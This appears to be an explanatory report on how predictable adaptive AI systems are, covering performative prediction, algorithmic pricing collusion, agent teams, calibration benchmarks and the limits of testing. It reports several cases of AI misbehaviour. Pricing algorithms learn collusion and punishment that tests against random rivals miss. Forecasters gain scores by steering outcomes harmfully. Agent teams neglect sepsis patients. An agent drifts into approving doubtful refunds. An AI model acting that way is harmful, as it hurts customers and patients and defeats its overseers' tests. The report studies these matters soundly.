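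A bank forecasts what share of a group of borrowers will default, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The extra interest pushes some borrowers into default, so the actual default rate is 0.2 plus half the forecast. A traffic service forecasts the chance of a jam on a bridge, and drivers stay away when the forecast is high. The actual chance of a jam is 1.0 minus 1.5 times the forecast, or zero if that would be negative. In both cases a forecast of 0.4 comes true, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

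Suppose both start with a forecast of 0.5 and then publish the latest actual rate as the next forecast.

| Round | Bank's forecast | Actual default rate | Traffic forecast | Actual chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.413 | 0.625 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.413 | 0.406 | 0.063 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.403 | 0.906 | 0 |

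The bank's distance from 0.4 halves each time, while the traffic service's grows by half, until its forecasts swing between 0 and 1 indefinitely. The service would have been right every day if it had started at exactly 0.4, but any small error would have set off the same swings.

The traffic service could fix this by correcting less. If it moved only a fifth of the way towards the latest result, its forecasts would go from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.425 and eventually settle at 0.4. But this works only because drivers do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "hermits", and people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, "trackers". If each extra point of forecast *added* 1.5 points to the actual rate, moving a fifth of the way would still make the error grow, by 10% a round. To correct safely, forecasters therefore need to know at least which way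 people react.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning from single numbers to machine-learning models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write *θ* for a model's parameters and *D(θ)* for the data that arise once people use the model. Its developer retrains it again and again, each time choosing the parameters that would have done best on the latest data:

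θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], for data z drawn from D(θ(current)).

Here *ℓ* is the loss, a penalty for bad predictions. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The constant *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, and this curvature keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little. The constant *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ/γ*. In the two examples above, with squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so *ε* has to be below 1 to guarantee that this distance shrinks. The bank meets this condition,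 with an *ε* of 0.5, but the bridge does not, with an *ε* of 1.5.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest average loss when each model is scored on the data it would produce. The bank's stable forecast of 0.4 has a Brier score of 0.24. If the bank instead forecast 0 and charged interest to match, 20% of borrowers would default rather than 40%. The forecast would be false, but its score would improve to 0.20.

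A forecaster can also earn a good score by doing harm. Suppose the default rate is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the forecast. The stable forecast is then about 0.67, with a score of 0.22. A bank that forecast that every borrower would default, and charged accordingly, would raise the default rate to 90% and get a better score of 0.10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the same point about forecasters in general, who gain both from being accurate and from making the outcome easier to predict. A regulator who rewarded manufacturers for accurately forecasting their products' failures would also have to monitor the number of failures.

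Perdomo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, but the bound is useful only when people react weakly to the model. In the first bank example the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible forecasts, so it rules nothing out.

When reactions are too strong or too sudden, a single stable model may not exist, or computing it may take impractically long. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that however people react, developers can still get stability by running one of many standard learning algorithms and choosing at random among the successive models it produces. This mixture is stable only in the sense that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. Like the coin-tossing forecaster, it can be stable and still give people very little information.

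The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But nurses who have used a pump for a year will not react to it as they did in the first week, so a hospital that went back to an old version would not get the old results. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to cases where the data depend on every model used so far.

### Pricing algorithms that learn from each other

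When several learning systems share a market, each is part of the environment that the others learn from. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists published an experiment in which two simulated firms sold similar but not identical products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each firm used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. In this experiment, each situation was a short record of both firms' recent prices.

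According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), these pricing algorithms learned only from their own profits but settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how one algorithm responded to a price cut by cutting its own price, after which prices slowly rose again.

Punishment keeps prices high because a firm that undercuts its rival can lose more than it gains. Suppose, for example, that each firm earns 10 a round at the high price and 5 at the competitive price, and that a firm earns 15 in the round when it undercuts its rival. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price for three rounds, the firm that undercut gains 5 and then loses 15, compared with keeping its price high.

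Testing one of these algorithms alone could easily miss this behaviour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that collusion cannot be the best response to a rival that sets prices at random, because such a rival never punishes a competitor. A regulator who tested each firm's algorithm against random prices might pass both, and then see prices rise when the two competed.

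Later work gives reasons to doubt that real markets behave like the simulation. Calvano's algorithms needed about a million rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that prices in one retail petrol study changed about once an hour, and at that pace a million rounds would take 114 years. More advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster, but only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices.

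Outcomes also depend on how many firms compete and which algorithms they use. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a 2021 experiment by Hettich with a more advanced algorithm. Profits fell quickly as firms joined the market, but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms. When one firm used the advanced algorithm and the other used Q-learning, the advanced algorithm exploited its slower rival instead of colluding with it.

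Other results suggest the problem is broader. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that prices can become stuck at a high level without any communication or instruction to collude, and that a test for punishment can miss this. Such prices are generally lawful in the United States, where a violation of competition law usually requires an agreement. A study cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that profit margins at German petrol stations in two-station markets rose when both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the simulations, although the rise in margins does not show what the software had learned.

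### Teams of AI agents

Tests of single agents can also mislead when agents are meant to cooperate. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one software agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. Both the single agent and the team had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both targets. The researchers wanted to see which target the agents would sacrifice.

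Teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so the team missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator who knew how a model behaved alone and how a team of its copies had done on one task could not have forecast how the team would do on the other.

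Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed missed patients they were less likely to fix the problem. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This finding is a statistical association, and it relies on another Claude model's labels of the agents' behaviour. The same explanation fit the news results less well.

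The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, it compared teams in which each person had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, where researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams often did less. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

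In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when the agents could not message each other, and about 70% when they could. The coordinator had every patient's information in one place, but missing information does not explain most of the teams' failures. When the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed. With stricter instructions about booking and follow-through, the teams' success rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The disadvantage of teams is therefore not a fixed property of the models, and a forecast of group behaviour has to account for the agents' instructions and how they can communicate.

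The way information is distributed among agents can change the result. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in 24 groups of nine chose between two services. A group finished all its jobs only if at least six agents chose service A and at least two chose B. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt, first giving everyone in a group the same number and then mixing the same numbers within groups. For one model, the mixing let nine groups finish all their jobs because more groups had the required split. The total number of agents choosing A barely changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216, so measuring only that total would have missed the effect.

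### Drift through accumulated interaction

A single agent can also change gradually as it works. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a term from a 2026 paper by Nannini and colleagues on AI agents under EU law. For example, an agent that handles refunds might save an accurate note whenever a customer complains about a refusal. After 200 notes, it might approve requests it would have refused in its first week. Customers who heard about this would send in more doubtful requests, which would produce more complaints and more notes. Nobody would have updated the model, and an inspector who read the notes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

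This shows how drift could happen but doesn't measure how fast or how far real agents drift. The pricing experiments come close to measuring that, since the algorithms' prices changed over a million rounds while their programs stayed the same. But those algorithms were designed to learn from every round, unlike an agent built on a frozen language model.

To measure the drift caused by saved notes, an operator could make two copies of the agent, wipe one copy's memory, and give both the same requests. Any consistent difference would come from the saved notes. The comparison would not show the change in the customers, so the operator would also have to check whether the requests had changed since the first week.

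### Steering without forecasting

Some researchers conclude from such feedback that regulators should learn to steer AI systems instead of trying to forecast them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large effects. They argue that it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone properly understands an AI system's effects on the world. They therefore want adaptive governance to begin early, with limited information, just as lockdowns work best early in a pandemic.

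*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* goes further and treats every regulation as a disturbance whose effects nobody can fully know beforehand. In its account, regulation aims to steer a system away from harmful patterns it tends to fall into. The paper supports this view with argument, not data.

Governments can act without detailed forecasts. If infections double every three days, waiting a week before acting means about five times as many cases. A health minister can decide to act early without knowing who will fall ill. But the minister needs the doubling time, which is a forecast, and some reason to think that closing schools will slow the spread.

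Steering always depends on this second kind of forecast, about what will change if somebody intervenes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* relies on such forecasts. It recommends finding places where a small intervention has a large effect, which requires predicting the effect, and it describes how regulation tends to push harm elsewhere as "a predictable failure mode". The traffic service could steer its forecasts to 0.4 with small corrections because it knew that drivers avoid jams. The same corrections would have made things worse in a bank run.

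Forecasts about interventions may not carry over from one setting to another either. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a lead agent to direct the others improved Claude teams of every size that shared a computing budget. When agents were arranging group meals and trips, the researchers reran failed attempts and let only a lead agent complete the booking. In 47% of these reruns, Opus 5 teams honoured the request they had previously ignored, compared with 46% in reruns with no change. A software check that blocked the booking until the agent had read all its messages raised the figure to 73%.

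## Measuring how predictable a system is

To measure how well a forecaster can predict a system, researchers record the forecasts, run the system, and score the forecasts against the results. The forecaster can be the system itself, a person who works with it, or a separate model trained on the system's test results.

The choice of forecaster limits what a forecast can cover. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system's confidence estimate concerns only its own success. An outside predictor can also forecast other results, such as biased answers.

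### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good forecasts of success are. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the agent succeeds. If a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence on many tasks, it should complete about 80% of them. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate.

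Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure both. For calibration, they sort *N* forecasts into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − the sum over all groups of (n / N) × | success rate in the group − average confidence in the group |,

where *n* is the number of forecasts in the group. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The Brier score reflects both qualities at once. Rabanser and colleagues publish one minus the Brier score so that higher is better, which means that a published 0.84 is an ordinary Brier score of 0.16.

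Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 60. Agent X reports a confidence of 0.95 on every task it completes and 0.05 on every task it fails. Agent Y reports 0.6 on every task.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (1 is best) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Discrimination (1 is best) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.0025 | 0.24 |

Agent Y is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 60% confidence in every answer and 60% of its answers are correct. Agent X's confidence is slightly too low for its correct answers and slightly too high for its wrong ones. But Agent X's owner can accept every answer with confidence above 50% and get 60 correct answers and no wrong ones. Agent Y's owner has to either accept all 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, or reject them all.

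An insurer who needs only the total number of failures would find the two agents' confidence figures about equally useful, because they add up to a forecast of 59 successes for Agent X and 60 for Agent Y. Anyone deciding on one task at a time needs discrimination, which means that confidence is higher on the tasks the agent completes than on the ones it fails.

### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation. In τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right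 state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

The group ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and caused faults in a fifth of the agents' tool calls. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four categories.

| Group | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Agents chose similar actions each time but varied the order. Results and costs often differed between runs |
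| Robustness | How far the success rate falls when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request | Most models coped well with failed tools and new formats. Rewording still hurt some of them |
| Predictability | The calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's reported confidence | Calibration improved in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
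| Safety | How often agents broke rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches were | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The group left safety out because an average could hide catastrophic behavior by an agent that is safe 99% of the time. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while success rates rose steadily. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task.

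Outcome consistency, the measure of whether repeated runs have the same result, has the formula

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the others and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Across the 15 agents, scores on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. An agent could get 0.84 by being completely consistent on three-quarters of the tasks and having one odd run in five on the rest.

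An early version of the study used a faulty formula that scored a task 0 if even one run differed from the rest. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, explains the correction, which followed reports from four readers. The corrected formula still scores agents too high when there are only five runs. An agent whose success on each run depended on a coin toss should score 0 but would average 0.2, because chance alone makes some tasks come out mostly one way.

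An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing most of the time. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent, which answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, tied for the highest outcome consistency, mostly because it nearly always failed.

### Do agents know when they will fail?

Rabanser and colleagues define "predictability" much more narrowly than this report has so far, asking only whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. An agent could get a perfect predictability score and still delete a customer's records in a way nobody expected, as long as it reported low confidence afterwards.

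The agent reports its confidence after finishing the task, with access to the full record of what it did. By then an airline agent may already have cancelled the wrong flight. Staff can use the report to decide which bookings to check, but not which requests to keep away from the agent. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because it is the only practical one for most users. Developers of the leading models don't give outsiders access to the models' internal probabilities, training a separate predictor requires labelled data, and running a second model to judge every task adds cost and delay.

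The other measures are better evidence of whether an outsider could predict the agent. A user who has seen an agent complete the same task in five out of five attempts can reasonably predict the result of the sixth attempt, whatever confidence the agent reports.

Results for individual models show why calibration and discrimination need separate scores. The table draws on the tracker's GAIA results and its pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who knows only the agent's success rate and gives it as the forecast for every task.

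| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score from the success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
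| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Only GPT-5.5 on GAIA clearly beats the forecaster in the last column. In four of the six rows, a buyer who knew the agent's success rate would have made better forecasts by using that rate for every task than by using the agent's confidence. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, was on average more confident when it failed than when it succeeded.

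From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the success rate, calibration and Brier score all improved, but discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell almost to the level of guessing. The older model's confidence figures were badly calibrated but separated its correct and wrong answers fairly well, so a buyer with some test results could work out how often answers at each confidence level were correct. A buyer could learn much less from the newer model's figures, even with similar test results.

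An agent that always reported 100% confidence and had Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate would get a calibration of 0.79, a discrimination of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.21. Gemini 3.5 Flash's actual scores are almost the same. If such an agent's success rate rose from 47% to 79%, its calibration would rise from 0.47 to 0.79. Some of the improvement in calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found may therefore have come from agents being right more often rather than from more accurate confidence estimates.

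Some of the improvement looks genuine. The best-calibrated agent on GAIA scored 0.97 for calibration while answering 68.5% of the questions correctly, which it could not have done by always reporting certainty. Its discrimination score of 0.80 tied for the highest. Rabanser and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated.

The τ-bench figures are based on little data. With 26 tasks and a success rate of about 80%, an agent fails only about five tasks per run, so one or two unusual failures can change its discrimination considerably.

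Mistakes in the benchmark can also make an agent look worse at judging its own work. If an agent is confident in a correct answer and the answer key is wrong, the agent appears overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration was 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 without known errors. In GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file or on websites that had copied the questions, so some successes may have come only from looking up the answer. The group has since fixed this fault.

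The tracker listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so there are no scores for Claude Opus 5, the model behind the agent teams in the experiments on shared resources. The last models the group added had much higher success rates, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Running the same tests on the latest agents could show whether this is still true.

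Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given warning of several well-known failures. They say, for example, that calibration tests would have exposed the overconfidence of New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses illegal advice. That is plausible, but only if the testers had thought to ask the chatbot legal questions.

### Can people anticipate errors?

People can try to predict either what a system will do or whether it will be right. Researchers usually score these predictions by the share that are correct, which can mislead. Someone who always predicts success for a system that succeeds 60% of the time will be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about the tasks. A fair test compares people's accuracy with that 60%.

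In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that users could not fully rely on language models' answers even to questions that people found easy, because the models still made some mistakes and people checking the answers missed some of them. Larger models trained to follow instructions also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided. Those models are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date. The method is still useful because it tests whether people can use their sense of a question's difficulty to decide when to check an answer.

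Developers often add explanations to help users judge a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reviews experiments on whether this works and reports mixed results. In one experiment, implausible explanations led people to underestimate how accurate an image classifier was. In another, explanations helped people judge whether a program's predictions of share prices were correct. In others, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

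Schuff and colleagues also developed a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system feels to its users. They started with 60 statements and cut them to six after expert reviews and interviews. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is the score. Two statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," concern overall predictability. Two concern whether the user has seen enough responses to predict the system, which corresponds to uncertainty from ignorance. The last two concern patterns and reasons in the system's behaviour, which Schuff and colleagues connect with randomness.

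Two studies of 200 people each tested the questionnaire, one with a program that classified shapes and the other with one that judged whether a text was positive or negative. The second study varied how randomly the program behaved and whether it explained its decisions. More randomness made people's predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable to them. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it.

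Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the added behaviour was random. But people did not notice the loss, which matters for governance because a supervisor could still feel in control of a system after its behaviour had become more random.

The effect of explanations may come partly from the questionnaire. One of its six statements is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions". A user who has just read an explanation has good reason to agree, whether or not the explanation helps them predict anything.

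People who found the program more predictable tended to predict it better, while people who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses can anticipate a pump's decisions would therefore learn more by asking them how predictable the pump feels than whether they trust it. It would learn most by asking them to predict the next fifty decisions and counting how many they get right.

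Schuff and colleagues compare this with a study of teaching, in which students learned more from classes where they took an active part but felt they had learned less, because the harder thinking felt like poor learning. If something similar happens with AI systems, an interface that makes a system seem easy to follow may lead users to overestimate how well they know it.

### Forecasting success from the demands of a task

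Researchers call a separate predictor an assessor. It doesn't depend on the agent reporting its own confidence honestly or on users' impressions of the agent. One example is the small model that chose which data-formatting tasks to give GPT-3.

Most assessors base their predictions on features of a task's text that mean little to people. These assessors can predict well on tasks like those in their training records but poorly on other tasks.

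*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes tasks by what they demand, using 18 scales. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, so it will still be usable as models improve. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

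Suppose a question describes a girl who goes away while somebody moves a marble, and asks where she will look for it. That question might get a 4 for understanding other people and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows if all A are B and no C are D might get a 0 for understanding other people but a 4 for logical reasoning.

The scale for the amount of work prevents the common mistake of confusing a long task with a hard one. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple additions right, and a test marks a set of ten as correct only if every sum is correct. The model will pass about 60% of the sets (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), although none of the additions is hard. Without the scale, a researcher might conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic. The researchers also record how easily a system could guess the answer, because a system that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option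 questions right by guessing.

To forecast how a system will do on a new task, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the system on a set of 16,108 questions that already have ratings on all 18 scales.
2. For each scale, plot how often the system succeeds at each level of demand, and summarise the curve as one ability score.
3. Train an assessor on the ratings and the system's results.
4. Have a language model rate the new task's demands, following written instructions for each scale, and use the assessor to turn the ratings into a probability of success.

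In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system scores only 2 on the second ability, where the task demands 4, so it is expected to fail. The comparison also helps identify a remedy, such as making the task less demanding of that ability or choosing a system with more of it. A trained assessor gives a better forecast than this rough, direct comparison.

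The researchers tested the method on 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. When new questions resembled those in the training records, assessors that used the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that worked directly from the text. Their advantage was greatest on kinds of task or whole benchmarks missing from those records. This makes sense because a law question and a chemistry question can have no words in common and still demand the same level of reasoning.

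A forecast can beat other assessors and still not be good enough to act on. A hospital would need to know how often the forecast was wrong on the kind of task the hospital had in mind, and whether it was more accurate than using the system's success rate as the forecast every time. The tests also used questions with answers that could be marked, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps and do harm before reaching a correct result. Zhou and colleagues see better forecasts on benchmarks as a first step towards forecasts for interactive and real-world use. They suggest that regulators could add scales for other properties, including ones that affect safety.

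A language model produces the ratings, which makes the method practical to use on thousands of tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked that the ratings agreed with people's, but if the model misjudges a new type of task, every forecast for that type will be wrong in the same direction. *Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions that can stand in for large ones.

The ability scores also help predict how a new model will differ from the old one. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length gained in logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other people. An operator who switches to a model of the same size that reasons at length should therefore expect better results on tasks that use those skills and little change on tasks that rely mainly on knowledge, and should test both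 kinds.

### What to measure again after a change

All these scores describe a system as it was during the test. If the system adapts, someone has to measure it again, but which measurements they repeat depends on what changed.

| What changed | What still holds | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| The system, through learning, saved notes or an update | The demand ratings of the tasks | The system's success, confidence and ability scores, and the accuracy of any assessor trained on its old results |
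| The tasks people give it | The system's results on the old tasks | The demands of a sample of new tasks, and how well the forecasts do on them |
| The people who use it | The system's results on fixed tests | How well the new users predict it, and how predictable it feels to them |

Demand ratings depend only on the task, so they remain useful however often the system changes. This gives the method a practical advantage over assessors trained only on one system's past failures. Zhou and colleagues also offer a smaller set of questions that gives similar ability scores, so frequent testing takes less work.

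Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals and after every update, with an automatic alert if any score changes by more than chance would explain. They count changes to an agent's instructions as updates, because even minor rewording can alter what the agent does. Monitoring the success rate alone is not enough, since an update can leave it unchanged but make failures harder to predict.

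Anyone testing a system that learns has to decide which version to test. Testing the factory version of the drug pump that keeps learning shows only how each pump behaved on its first day. A hospital could instead copy the current limits from pumps on several wards and run every copy on the same set of simulated patients. If the copies behaved differently, a single score for the whole model would be misleading, and each ward would need its own score.

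Memory also complicates repeated runs. An agent that saves notes may succeed on its second attempt because it remembers the first. The tester has to restore the same memory before every run to measure randomness, but keep the memory between runs to measure how the agent changes with experience. Mixing the two measurements would make a steadily improving agent look erratic.

A system's Brier score can improve after a change without its forecasts getting better. Suppose Agent Y always reports 0.6, and learning raises its success rate from 60 to 80 of 100 tasks. Its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20, although its calibration falls from 1 to 0.8. A forecaster who always reported the current success rate would have matched Agent Y's score before the change, but would score 0.16 after it.

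## How much testing can show, and what a change undoes

Scores for consistency and calibration measure how a system usually performs. A regulator also has to worry about failures so rare that a test may not include one. Suppose the infusion pump with frozen limits gives 1,000 test doses and none is dangerous. The pump may never give a dangerous dose, or it may give one too rarely for 1,000 doses to reveal it.

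### The rule of three

If every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and no trial affects another, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises. To find the *p* at which it reaches 5%, a tester solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of *n* successes would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound. For the pump, the bound is 3 dangerous doses in 1,000, and another 9,000 safe doses would lower it to 3 in 10,000.

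The rule works the same way for hours or miles. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect aircraft systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand copies running at once would take about 342 years.

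In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software needs, and that combining separately written programs does not solve the problem. If two programs each failed once in 32,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together only about once in a billion hours. Testing 100 copies of each program for about 40 days would be enough to establish the individual failure rates. But separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence would take as much testing as using two programs was supposed to save.

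Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with almost no idea of a system's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another *t* hours. Good design practice and experience with similar products can improve those odds, but not nearly enough to reach a billion hours.

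These arguments limit what anyone can show before a system goes into use. They don't limit how safe it can be.

### Driverless miles

Road deaths happen much more often than once in a billion hours of driving, so testing has a better chance of showing that a driverless car is safe enough. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much testing that would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

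Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven about that far. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) put its total at 271 million driverless miles in September 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would have passed 275 million roughly a week after the period its September figures cover.

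However, Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the figure for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, because it would have only a 23% chance of covering 271 million miles without a death.

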